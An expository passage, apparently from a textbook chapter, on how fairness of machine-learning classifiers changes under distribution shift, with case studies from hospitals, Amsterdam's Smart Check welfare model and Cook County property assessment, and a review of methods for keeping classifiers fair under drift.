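Moving a model to another hospital usually changes more at once than keeping it in the same one for a few years. For example, the accuracy gap between age groups for Schrouff and colleagues' skin-condition model rose from 1.05 points in the United States to 12.86 in Colombia. A prediction counted as accurate if the right condition was among the model's three best guesses. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.9% for patients aged 18 to 29, and from 87.8% to 69.0% for those aged 65 or over. The gap between women and men stayed at about 1 point, so a developer who checked only sex would have concluded that fairness carried over.

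The reweighting test that Schrouff and colleagues used to find out what had changed has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph. In the skin case, age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all three influence the photographs.
2. For each variable, train a classifier to tell which population a patient comes from, using only the variable's direct causes in the graph.
3. Use that classifier's estimates to weight the patients, so that those causes have the same distribution in both populations.
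4. Compare the weighted averages of the variable. If they still differ, the move has changed the variable in a way that its causes don't explain.

Suppose eczema affects 10% of younger and 20% of older patients in both the US and Colombia. If 20% of US patients and 40% of Colombian patients are older, the overall rates are 12% and 14%. If we weight the two age groups equally, both rates become 15%, so age explains the whole difference. If the weighted rates still differed, the frequency of eczema among people of the same age would differ between the countries too.

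Patients, conditions and photographs all changed between the United States and Colombia. Schrouff and colleagues explain that these often change together when a single unrecorded factor affects several of them. For instance, a new camera changes the images, and it also changes who the patients are if some groups have better access to it. A move to another country's clinics can bring different referral habits, equipment and patients at once.

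Differences in how common each condition is cannot explain the whole age gap. For seborrheic keratosis, a benign skin growth, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States. Schrouff and colleagues broadened the US training data with cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, but the age gap in Colombia barely changed. Judged by the model's single best guess, it was about 11.5 points without the extra cases and 11.4 points with them.

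The test is better at finding changes than at ruling them out. It requires a correct causal graph and recorded outcomes from the new place, and it can't detect changes in variables nobody recorded. It also has little power when the two populations are very different, because a few unusual patients then receive most of the weight.

### Fairness corrections in new wards and hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues also studied a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on 80% of the data from 17,641 patients in general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. Without a fairness constraint, the accuracy gap between the sexes rose from about 1 point to 2.7, and the parity gap from 0.2 to 1.6.

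The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit. However, the model was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively accurate for them in the cardiac units. The gap can therefore stay the same size even when the group that is worse off changes.

Here the test detected changes in age, sex, five kinds of previous illness and treatments. It detected no remaining change in laboratory results or in how often stays were long, but this is weak evidence that they stayed the same, because the two sets of patients were easy to tell apart. The records given to the model omitted the reason for admission, which affects nearly everything else about a patient's stay.

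Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the finished model's predictions to make them fair between age groups, which the surgical study had not done. They fitted one correction for demographic parity and another for equalized odds, both on data from the general units.

| Largest gap between age groups | General units, corrected | Cardiac units, uncorrected | Cardiac units, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
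| Demographic parity | Almost 0 | 6.6 points | 7.8 points |
| Equalized odds | Almost 0 | 5 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy, with the equalized odds correction | 0.8 points | 7 points | 11.4 points |

Both corrections worked almost perfectly on the patients they were fitted to. In the cardiac units, the parity correction brought no benefit, since the rise from 6.6 to 7.8 points is within the variation between training runs. The equalized odds correction made the gap there about three times as large as with no correction.

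A correction can cause this harm because it is fitted to the old difference between groups. If a model's selection rate is 5 points too high for older patients in one ward, the correction lowers it by about 5 points. In another ward, the rate may already be 3 points too low, and the same correction would make it about 8 points too low. The reversal for patients aged 45 to 64 suggests something similar happened in the cardiac units.

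This comparison shows that a classifier can satisfy a fairness criterion almost exactly on one population and violate it badly on another in the same hospital. Because the comparison is between wards, it can't show how quickly a classifier would become unfair over time in one ward.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of chest X-rays, found that such failures are common but not universal. The researchers trained 3,456 models on images from Boston, and trained many of these models with methods meant to reduce gaps between groups. Some methods gave underrepresented groups more weight, and others removed information about group membership from the model's internal representations. In Boston, several methods closed large gaps with little loss of overall performance. One such gap was in detecting an enlarged heart,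 where the rate of missed cases for a model trained without these methods differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on images from other hospitals to see whether the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. They calculated a correlation for each of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so fairness in Boston closely predicted fairness elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were weakly positive. A high correlation shows only that the ranking of models carried over, and every model could still have become less fair.

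There is less evidence on how fairness methods perform over time within one hospital. In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) used Stanford records from 2016 to 2019 to train models that predict deaths among heart failure patients, and tested them on records from 2021 to 2024. They gave small racial groups more influence by weighting them more heavily, copying their records or generating artificial patients. They aimed to make every group count equally in training, which is a looser requirement than equal selection rates or error rates.

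None of these methods consistently improved the models' ability to rank patients within each group. Without them, every model flagged fewer than 5% of the patients who died. A model that flags almost nobody has nearly equal selection rates whatever it was trained for, so equal rates would be little evidence of fairness here. Some methods raised the true positive rate for some groups by up to 15 percentage points, but the gains depended on the type of model and the threshold.

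Kumar and Rose also trained models on Boston records, which show why extra weight can't replace missing data. Only 45 of the 43,663 hospitalizations were of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, and about six of those ended in death. Making this group as large as the White group by copying records would mean using each one about 658 times, but the model's estimate of these patients' risk factors would still depend on the same six or so deaths.

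## Two government systems observed in use

Most of the hospital studies ran models on stored records, and the predictions didn't affect anyone's treatment. Amsterdam and Cook County, Illinois, used their systems on real people, and outsiders later analyzed the results. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a fairness-trained classifier that passed a fairness test but was then biased in use. Cook County's system estimates home values and was trained without a fairness constraint. Its outputs stayed fixed for years while house prices changed, which makes the effect of drift unusually easy to measure.

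### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing a model in 2019 to take over the first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

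Smart Check calculates a risk score from 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flags every application that scores above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postal codes that could stand in for ethnicity. A flag is a positive prediction in the statistical sense, even though it is unfavorable to the applicant.

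The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of people caseworkers had already picked out as suspicious, so the training data looked very different from the welfare population. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

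The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city checked its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

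Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also practical, since the city could calculate it without knowing how many unflagged applications contained errors. Its disadvantage is that it depends on each group's base rate.

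### The reweighting and the pilot

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, much as Kamiran and Calders did for their ten job applicants. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases.

The table above allows a rough estimate of such weights. Dividing its second row by its third gives the share of each group that was not worth investigating. The remaining shares, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants, are the base rates of cases worth investigating. If the groups were equal in size, Kamiran and Calders' formula would give a weight of 0.89 to each non-Dutch case worth investigating and 1.14 to each Dutch one. If the base rates changed, these weights would no longer fit the population.

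After the reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities were almost equal. The model also seemed better than caseworkers at finding applications worth a closer look. The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

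The city did not try to correct other biases, and the model apparently still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equality between broad nationality groups could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

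The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' flags.

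Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about another 12 months. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

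### Possible causes of the reversal

Lighthouse Reports describes a reversal in bias between the first model, tested on older applications, and the reweighted model, used on newer ones. Both the model and the applicants changed between those two measurements. For nationality, a better baseline is the reweighted model's result on the older applications, which was close to equality. The change to explain is therefore from near-equality to bias against Dutch applicants. For sex, however, the direction of the bias seems to have reversed.

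The difference between the training data and ordinary applicants is a likely cause of the excess flags, because a model trained on data in which half the cases are positive tends to flag too many people when few of the people it screens are positive cases. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low for the pilot and that raising it would have fixed the problem.

But a lower base rate doesn't easily explain the bias by nationality. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, in data with base rates of 60% for non-Dutch and 47% for Dutch applicants. Its false positive rates would have been 35% and 26%, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants didn't need investigating. If both base rates then fell to 7% and nothing else changed, the model would wrongly flag 32% of non-Dutch and 25% of Dutch applicants. Needless investigations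 would roughly double, which would fit the pilot's poor performance, but the bias would be against non-Dutch applicants, while the city found bias against Dutch applicants. For base rates alone to produce that bias, with 7% of Dutch applicants worth investigating, more than 29% of non-Dutch applicants would have to be worth investigating.

A threshold that is far too low can turn a bias against one group into a bias against the other. If the model flags everybody, it wrongly flags all the applicants who are not worth investigating. In the older data, they made up 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. But the effect is small when few people in either group are worth investigating. With base rates of 7% and 9%, the model would wrongly flag 93% of one group and 91% of the other.

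The applicants may also have changed. The older applications date from the COVID-19 pandemic and cover almost a year, while the pilot covered one summer more than a year later. People who lost work in a lockdown might have different assets and housing histories from people who apply after finishing their studies in June. If such differences affected men and women unequally, a fixed model would start to flag the two groups at different rates. Drift could therefore be the cause, but nobody has shown that it was. The published accounts don't compare the 15 inputs in the two periods.

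Another possibility is that the reviewers' verdicts changed. Whether an application is worth investigating is a judgment, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Suppose the model flags 200 of 800 men and 200 of 800 women. If reviewers agree with 100 of the flags on men and 78 of the flags on women, there are 100 false positives among men and 122 among women. That is 22% more for women, even though the model flags both sexes equally often. The women's applications might have been in better order, or the reviewers might have been quicker to clear women. Reviewers may also judge differently in a test without consequences than when their verdict starts an investigation.

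The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' errors had. This could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if reviewers cleared those groups more readily, whether the pilot or a caseworker had flagged them.

Flagging rates would help distinguish these explanations. A fixed model with a fixed threshold can flag a larger share of women only if women's applications have changed. If it flagged the same share of each group in both periods and only the share of wrong flags changed, the cause must be a change in how applications relate to verdicts. Lighthouse Reports obtained the counts needed for this comparison, but in its written analysis it calls the new bias hard to explain and doesn't use the counts to test the possible causes.

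Chance is harder to dismiss than the accounts of the pilot suggest. They give the total of nearly 1,600 applications but not the number from each group. If half came from women, the precision of the 22% difference depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged:

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
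| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 30% | 36.6% | 6.6 points | 2.4 points |

A gap the size of the one in the first row could easily arise by chance. The second row is borderline, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the third. Lighthouse Reports also compared eight overlapping groupings, including three different age limits, which makes a chance gap more likely. With the rates in the second row, the city would have needed about 2,800 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the sexes. At the pilot's pace, that would have taken just over five months, so de Koning's 12 months would have been enough.

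The earlier success may also have been partly due to chance. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so only a model that did well on the older data could reach the pilot. Such a model tends to do somewhat worse on new data, as Cotter and colleagues found even when the population stayed the same.

The city had not corrected the bias by sex, which explains why there could be a gap between men and women, but not why the gap reversed. If the old bias had persisted, the model would have kept flagging too many men.

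The data are also open to doubt. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same.

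### Property assessment in Cook County

Cook County, which contains Chicago and many of its suburbs, taxes each home in proportion to an official estimate of its market value. If a home worth $100,000 is assessed at $90,000, its assessment ratio is 0.9. The tax is fair when homes of every price have the same ratio. Assessors in many American counties overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so the owners of cheap homes pay more tax per dollar of actual value.

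Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measures this with a slope. If $A$ is the official value and $P$ the sale price, the slope is $\beta$ in

$$\ln\frac{A}{P}=\alpha+\beta\ln P.$$

A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio on average. With a slope of −0.46, a home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio about 27% lower.

Until 2018, the county valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township, then adjusted the values by hand without documenting the changes. Using one linear formula for a whole township pulls estimates toward the middle, which overvalues cheap homes. The new system uses gradient-boosted trees and more detailed location data, such as flood risk and distance to public transport.

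The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so every home gets a new value every three years and mostly keeps it in between. The new system therefore reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Areas it had not yet reached could serve as a comparison.

This allowed Liu to use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the suburbs' change from Chicago's to remove influences that affected the slope everywhere. If Chicago's slope rose by 0.25 after the new values arrived and the suburbs' rose by 0.03 in the same months, the estimated effect would be 0.22. The method assumes that without the new system, Chicago's slope would have changed as the suburbs' did. Liu compared homes sold in the same township and quarter, so neither a general rise in prices nor the county's roughly 10% cut in official values during the pandemic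 could by itself produce an effect.

| | Chicago, 2021 | Northern suburbs, 2022 | Southern suburbs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the old values | 40.0% | 17.1% | 26.7% |
| Average error of the new values | 28.0% | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| Slope before the new system | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Estimated effect on the slope | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

In Chicago, the new system removed about half of the distortion. The official value of a home sold for $200,000 fell by about 19% relative to that of a home sold for $543,000. If the whole change came from lowering the cheaper home's value, its owner would save about $660 a year. The effect appeared in the first quarter of 2021, lasted for the two years that Liu followed, and remained after appeals, which owners of expensive homes use more. The effects in the suburbs were too small to distinguish from zero.

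The estimates for Chicago are based on 176,567 sales, but the county introduced the system in only three regions, so local coincidences are hard to rule out. Liu's preferred test gives p-values of 0.03 or 0.08, depending on whether the analysis accounts for the racial makeup of neighborhoods. A stricter test, which measures how often a random choice of region would show an effect as large, cannot give a p-value below one third with three regions. Liu also checked whether the new assessor, who took office in late 2018, had made valuations fairer by other means. The assessor revalued the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern suburbs in 2020, still using township-level models, and these revaluations moved the slope by at most 0.05.

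The county did not train the model for fairness, but in 2021 it adjusted the finished predictions to keep cheap homes from being overvalued. It grouped the homes in each township by predicted value and shifted whole groups toward recent sale prices. Later versions dropped this step. Chicago's slope was −0.45 in 2018, −0.21 in 2021 with the adjustment, and −0.29 when the city received new values in 2024 without it. So most of the improvement did not require the adjustment, though Liu cannot tell how much it contributed in 2021.

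Liu also compared equally priced homes in neighborhoods with different shares of Black and Hispanic residents. Before 2021, the ratio in Chicago was lower where these shares were higher, probably because the old model valued each home partly by its neighborhood's average. The new system seems to have reduced this difference, though the evidence is weaker. Making valuations fairer in this way raises the values and taxes of homes in minority neighborhoods relative to those of equally priced homes elsewhere.

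### Fixed values that became fairer

In 2017, the southern suburbs had a slope of −0.46, slightly worse than Chicago's. By 2020, the slope was −0.38, using the same official values from 2017. The ratio for a home twice as expensive as another was 27% lower in 2017 and 23% lower in 2020.

This happened because prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighborhoods. For example, a home worth $50,000 with an official value of $60,000 has a ratio of 1.2, and one worth $500,000 with an official value of $450,000 has a ratio of 0.9. The owner of the cheaper home pays a third more tax per dollar of market value. If the cheaper home's price then rises by 50% and the other's by 20%, while the official values stay the same, the ratios become 0.8 and 0.75, and the owner of the cheaper home pays only 7% more per dollar.

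In the southern suburbs, prices nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Liu found the same pattern in repeated sales of the same homes, so a change in which homes came up for sale can't account for the difference. By 2022, homes in the cheapest neighborhoods sold for 2.5 times their 2015 price, and those in the most expensive sold for 1.4 times. Liu excluded pairs of sales with very large price changes, which often involved homes renovated for a quick resale.

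The official values stayed the same between 2017 and 2020, so only prices and the selection of homes sold could have moved the slope, not a change in a model. This process does not generally favor fairness. If prices had risen fastest in expensive neighborhoods, the owners of cheap homes would have become worse off relative to other owners. Liu cites earlier research on Detroit, where official values became much less fair because market prices fell faster than the assessor lowered the official values.

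The county's system kept its outputs fixed while the true values changed, unlike a lender's classifier, which makes a new prediction for each applicant. The change in values is closest to a concept shift, because the same house, with the same number of rooms, is worth more than before. Insurance premiums and loan terms are similar if a company calculates them once and keeps them for years.

The slope somewhat overstates the unfairness because sale prices depend partly on chance. If two homes are each worth $100,000 and the assessor values both correctly, one might still sell for $90,000 in a slow market and the other for $110,000 to an eager buyer. Their ratios of assessed value to sale price are then 1.11 and 0.91, so the home that sold for less looks overvalued even though the assessor made no mistake. This effect is strongest among similar homes in the same neighborhood.

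Comparing neighborhoods instead of single homes averages out much of this noise and shows a larger change. The slope between neighborhoods in the southern suburbs rose from −0.23 in 2017 to −0.05 in 2020, while the 2017 values were still in use. New values in 2020 raised it by 0.03, and by 2022 further price changes had brought it to +0.05, so cheap neighborhoods as a whole were no longer overvalued relative to expensive ones.

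### Why the same system had different effects

The southern suburbs therefore had little unfairness between neighborhoods left to remove when the new system arrived. A revaluation replaces every home's old value with a new estimate, so its apparent effect depends on how unfair the old values had become. The slope between neighborhoods went from −0.12 to +0.10 in Chicago and from +0.05 to −0.08 in the southern suburbs, where the new values were slightly worse for cheap neighborhoods than the old ones. Liu attributes about half of the difference between these two changes to the different starting points.

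The other half comes from where the new values ended up, which Liu attributes largely to a turn in the housing market. Prices in the cheapest southern neighborhoods rose 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but only 4% in 2023, less than in the most expensive ones. The model valued each neighborhood at about the level its prices had reached, and when the boom stopped, those values were highest relative to sale prices in the neighborhoods where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, the boom in cheap neighborhoods slowed but continued, so the new values there soon fell behind sale prices, which favored the owners.

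Accuracy also had less room to improve. The 2020 revaluation had already lowered the average error in the southern suburbs from 35.7% to 26.7%, about the level that Chicago reached with the new system. The northern suburbs' values had been even more accurate. But the new system could still improve fairness in the northern suburbs, where the next revaluation, in 2025, raised the slope by 0.105.

Liu's explanation for the southern suburbs is less secure than the estimate for Chicago. By 2023 the other two regions already had the new system, so no region without it remained for comparison. To test whether the end of the boom hurt the new type of model in particular, Liu rebuilt simplified versions of the models from the county's archived data. The tree-based model matched or slightly beat a simple regression from 2019 to 2022, then did 0.7 percentage points worse in 2023. This result fits the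 explanation, but these were not the models the county used.

### What a case report and a natural experiment can establish

If the measured gaps were not due to chance, the Amsterdam pilot shows that a city can adjust a classifier for fairness, test it on recent applications and still find it biased in use. One case can't show how often this happens. The pilot also can't identify the cause, because the applicants, the season and the stakes for reviewers all changed at once, and no group of applications stayed under the old conditions.

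Reports conflict on whether the city could compare Smart Check with its old process during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had randomly assigned applications to Smart Check or to caseworkers, and hidden from reviewers which of the two had flagged each application, a sudden change in applicants or in reviewers' standards would have affected both groups similarly. If Smart Check had then become biased against women and the caseworkers had not, the city would have had reason to blame the model. To learn whether drift was responsible, the city would also have had to run the reweighted model on old and new applications and have the same reviewers judge both sets without knowing their dates.

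Cook County's staggered schedule, though not designed for research, provided a comparison between regions, and sale prices provided a measure of true value independent of the assessor's judgment. Liu could therefore estimate the effect of the new system and separately observe the effect of market changes while official values stayed fixed. The second finding needs fewer assumptions because it requires no comparison region. Neither finding concerns a classifier trained to meet a fairness criterion, so the size of the drift in Cook County can't be used to estimate how much of Smart Check's bias came from a change in its applicants.

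## Tests of methods meant to keep classifiers fair under drift

Researchers have designed methods to keep a classifier fair when its population changes. Barrainkua and colleagues sort them by what the developer knows about the new population. Adaptive methods use some information about it, such as recent loan applications whose outcomes are still unknown. Robust methods use none and are meant to prepare the classifier for many possible populations. A lender usually has this year's applications long before it learns who repaid, so many methods are designed to work without new outcomes.

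The methods cover the kinds of shift unevenly. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods, of which eleven handle only covariate shift and one handles only base-rate shift. In 2022, Barrainkua and colleagues sorted the methods that use new data into eight situations, based on whether the data include outcomes, whether they include group membership, and whether the protected attribute is still the same. They found no method for three of these situations, and in all three the developer doesn't know which group each new person belongs to.

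### Training on new applications without outcomes

The simplest way to use new applications is to reweight the old ones to match them. If people with short credit histories were 5% of past applicants and are 20% of this year's, each of those past applicants counts four times. But if the lender has only ten past applicants of a kind that now makes up a tenth of all applications, those ten people carry a tenth of the total weight.

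Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, proposed a more cautious method. It trains the classifier against the worst outcomes that are still consistent with the old data:

1. The developer collects old applications with outcomes and new applications without them, and records everyone's group.
2. A second model, the adversary, assigns each new application a chance of repayment. It tries to make the classifier look as bad as possible. However, when applied to the old applications, it has to reproduce known averages, such as the average income of people who repaid. It must also match an estimate of how many people in each group would repay.
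3. The classifier adjusts its predictions to do as well as it can against the adversary, and the two alternate until neither can improve.
4. The algorithm changes the weight on fairness until the estimated gap in true positive rates is zero.

In symbols, the classifier $P$ and the adversary $Q$ solve

$$\min_P\,\max_Q\;\;\text{error}(P,Q)+\mu\,\text{gap}(P,Q),$$

where $\mu$ is the weight on fairness, and both terms use the new applications and the adversary's outcomes. Without the fairness term, the classifier becomes less certain about people who are rare in the old data. If a kind of applicant is four times as common as before, the formula divides the log-odds of repayment by four, so an 88% chance becomes 62%.

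The method assumes covariate shift. If interest rates rise and people with the same income and debts default more often, the old averages no longer apply, and the adversary's worst case may be milder than what actually happens. The problem is much easier for demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes, so the developer can require equal selection rates directly on the new applications.

Rezaei and colleagues compared their method with six others on equal opportunity, using four small datasets: COMPAS, German credit records, a survey of drug use, and heart patients. To create a shift, they summarized each person's inputs in a single number, then drew the old and new samples from different parts of its range. They used three strengths of shift on each dataset, for 12 comparisons, and repeated each one ten times. Their method had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of the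 12. In four of those ten, it also matched or beat all six others on prediction error.

Ordinary fairness training also failed under shift. On COMPAS, Hardt and colleagues' threshold method became less fair as the shift grew. But at the larger shifts, the new method gave fairness a weight close to zero, and a method that ignored fairness did about as well, so the shift itself had probably helped fairness. On the drug data, the new method did poorly when the shift was mild, and its results depended heavily on the estimate of how common each kind of person had become. The heart data have only 452 patients, with about 180 in each sample. If half of a sample had the condition and the sexes were equally represented, the gap measured in one run would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

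### Choosing inputs that are safe to use

A developer may have no new data but know what is likely to change. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, use a causal graph to turn that knowledge into a choice of inputs. In their example, a clinic predicts flu from a patient's exposure to the virus, age group and temperature. Other clinics have a different mix of ages and measure temperature differently. The method has four steps:

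1. Draw a graph of what influences what, and mark the variables that may change between clinics.
2. Rank all possible sets of inputs by how accurately they predict the outcome in the old data.
3. Starting with the most accurate set, use the graph to check two conditions. The chance of the outcome for given inputs must stay the same in every clinic, and so must whatever the fairness criterion depends on. For equalized odds, this is the distribution of the inputs among people with the same group and outcome.
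4. Train a classifier on the first set that passes, with an ordinary fairness constraint. If no set passes, return no classifier.

In the flu example, the method drops temperature and keeps exposure and age. In simulations with a large shift, dropping temperature made the model more accurate in the new clinics but much less fair. Adding the fairness constraint removed most of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy. When the shift was small, the method lost accuracy unnecessarily by dropping temperature, which would still have been useful.

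The method requires a correct graph, and for equalized odds, checking the two conditions requires outcomes from the new population. The method also doesn't cover direct changes in the outcome, including base-rate shift. No choice of inputs helps if, for example, a factory closes and people in one group default more often for reasons that don't appear in their applications.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method on predicting acute kidney injury in about 24,000 hospital patients. They split the patients at random into training and test data, then altered both sets so that they differed. They removed half of the women from the training data, which lowered women's share from 40% to 25%, and deleted one blood test from half of the test records. The method made its predictions without that blood test. Adding the fairness constraint reduced the largest violation of equalized odds by 47%,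 while a measure of predictive performance fell by only 0.8%.

The experiment favored the method, because the researchers deleted the same blood test that they had marked as unreliable in their graph. A real hospital would have to guess which tests its doctors will order less often in three years. Singh and colleagues also caution that, because they filled the gaps with average values, the results partly depend on how well each model handles missing data.

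### Returning a model only if it passes a fairness test

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) introduced Shifty, a family of algorithms, in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. The developer states how the mix of groups may change, either as exact proportions or as ranges. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper limit on the model's unfairness under the stated mix, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%. It returns the model only if this limit is low enough.

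Parity survives a pure group-mix shift, so the method is useful mainly when a second attribute shifts. In the earlier example, a parity gap of 8 points opened between women and men when the share of women applicants who were under 30 rose from 50% to 70%. Suppose the lender expects a rise of at most that size, allows a gap of up to 10 points, and has 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the second part of its data. The standard error is then about 2.2 points and the 95% limit is about 11.5 points, which is above the allowed gap, so the algorithm returns no model. With 10,000 of each sex, the limit is about 9.1 points and the model passes.

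The guarantee assumes that the kinds of applications within each subgroup stay the same, so that next year's young women apply with files like this year's. It also holds only within the stated ranges, and the gap grows to 14 points if the share of women under 30 reaches 85%.

Giguere and colleagues tested a version of their method based on Student's t-test on the Adult dataset and on data from Brazilian students' university entrance exams and later results. They report that their models stayed fair when the mix of people changed, while models trained with existing methods did not.

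*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared Shifty with a method designed for changes in how strongly outcomes are associated with group membership. This method adjusts the training data to match the expected association and then trains a new model, while Shifty chooses among models trained on the original data. The other method was fairer and about as accurate or more accurate, even though Shifty was given the exact test distribution. Shifty still improved on ordinary fairness training, with parity gaps of 2.4 points on artificial data and 2.9 on COMPAS. When Shifty had to satisfy both parity and equalized odds, its measured unfairness on COMPAS rose to 0.162.

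### Certificates for every population within a set distance

A certificate is a calculated upper limit on unfairness that holds for every population close enough to the data. Chen and colleagues produced an early example and compared their bounds with real census changes. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much people's records would have to change, on average, to turn one population into the other.

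To find the worst case, their algorithm calculates how far each person is from getting the opposite decision. It then looks for changes that would widen the gap, which means approving declined members of one group and declining approved members of the other. It makes the most cost-effective changes first and stops when it has used up the allowed distance. In the simplest version, each person's record can move by at most $\delta$, and the result is

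$$\text{worst gap}=\text{gap}+r_A(\delta)+s_B(\delta).$$

Here $r_A(\delta)$ is the share of group A that the lender declines but that falls within $\delta$ of approval, and $s_B(\delta)$ is the share of group B that it approves but that falls within $\delta$ of being declined. If the lender now approves both groups at the same rate and these shares are 3% and 4%, the gap could reach 7 percentage points. A full certificate also covers the case with the groups swapped.

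When the limit applies to the average movement instead, small groups are more vulnerable. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, reversing the decisions on 1% of all applicants can change B's selection rate by 10 percentage points.

The definition doesn't let anyone change group or outcome, so it formally excludes base-rate shift and group-mix shift. The limit for demographic parity still holds, however, if a change in base rates moves the applications in each group by less than the allowed distance, because selection rates depend only on those applications.

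Choosing that distance is the harder problem. Suppose repayers earn on average one standard deviation more than defaulters, and the base rate in group B, which is half of all applicants, falls from 50% to 30%. Group B's average income then falls by 0.2 standard deviations. If the lender measures distance in standard deviations, the old and new populations are at least 0.14 apart, while the main test by Ehyaei and colleagues used a distance of 0.01.

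Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 records from a dataset of home equity credit applications, trained a classifier and calculated its certificate. They repeated this 10,000 times. The certificate was usually higher than the gap on the full dataset, as it should be. This shows protection against sampling noise, but because all the samples came from that same dataset, the experiment didn't test protection against a change in population.

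### Re-estimating base rates and resetting thresholds

Asiaee and Aryan, who proved that parity can't generally hold under two sets of base rates, also propose a way to restore it. Their method adjusts a finished model, using new applications without outcomes:

1. **Estimate the new base rates.** One way is to solve the selection-rate formula for the base rate:

$$\pi'_a=\frac{\text{SR}'_a-\text{FPR}_a}{\text{TPR}_a-\text{FPR}_a}.$$

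If the model had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and it now selects 38% of group B, the estimated base rate is (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 30%.

2. **Correct each applicant's probability.** The method multiplies the odds of repayment by the group's new base-rate odds divided by its old ones. If the base rate fell from 50% to 30%, the factor is 3/7, and a 60% chance of repayment becomes 39%.

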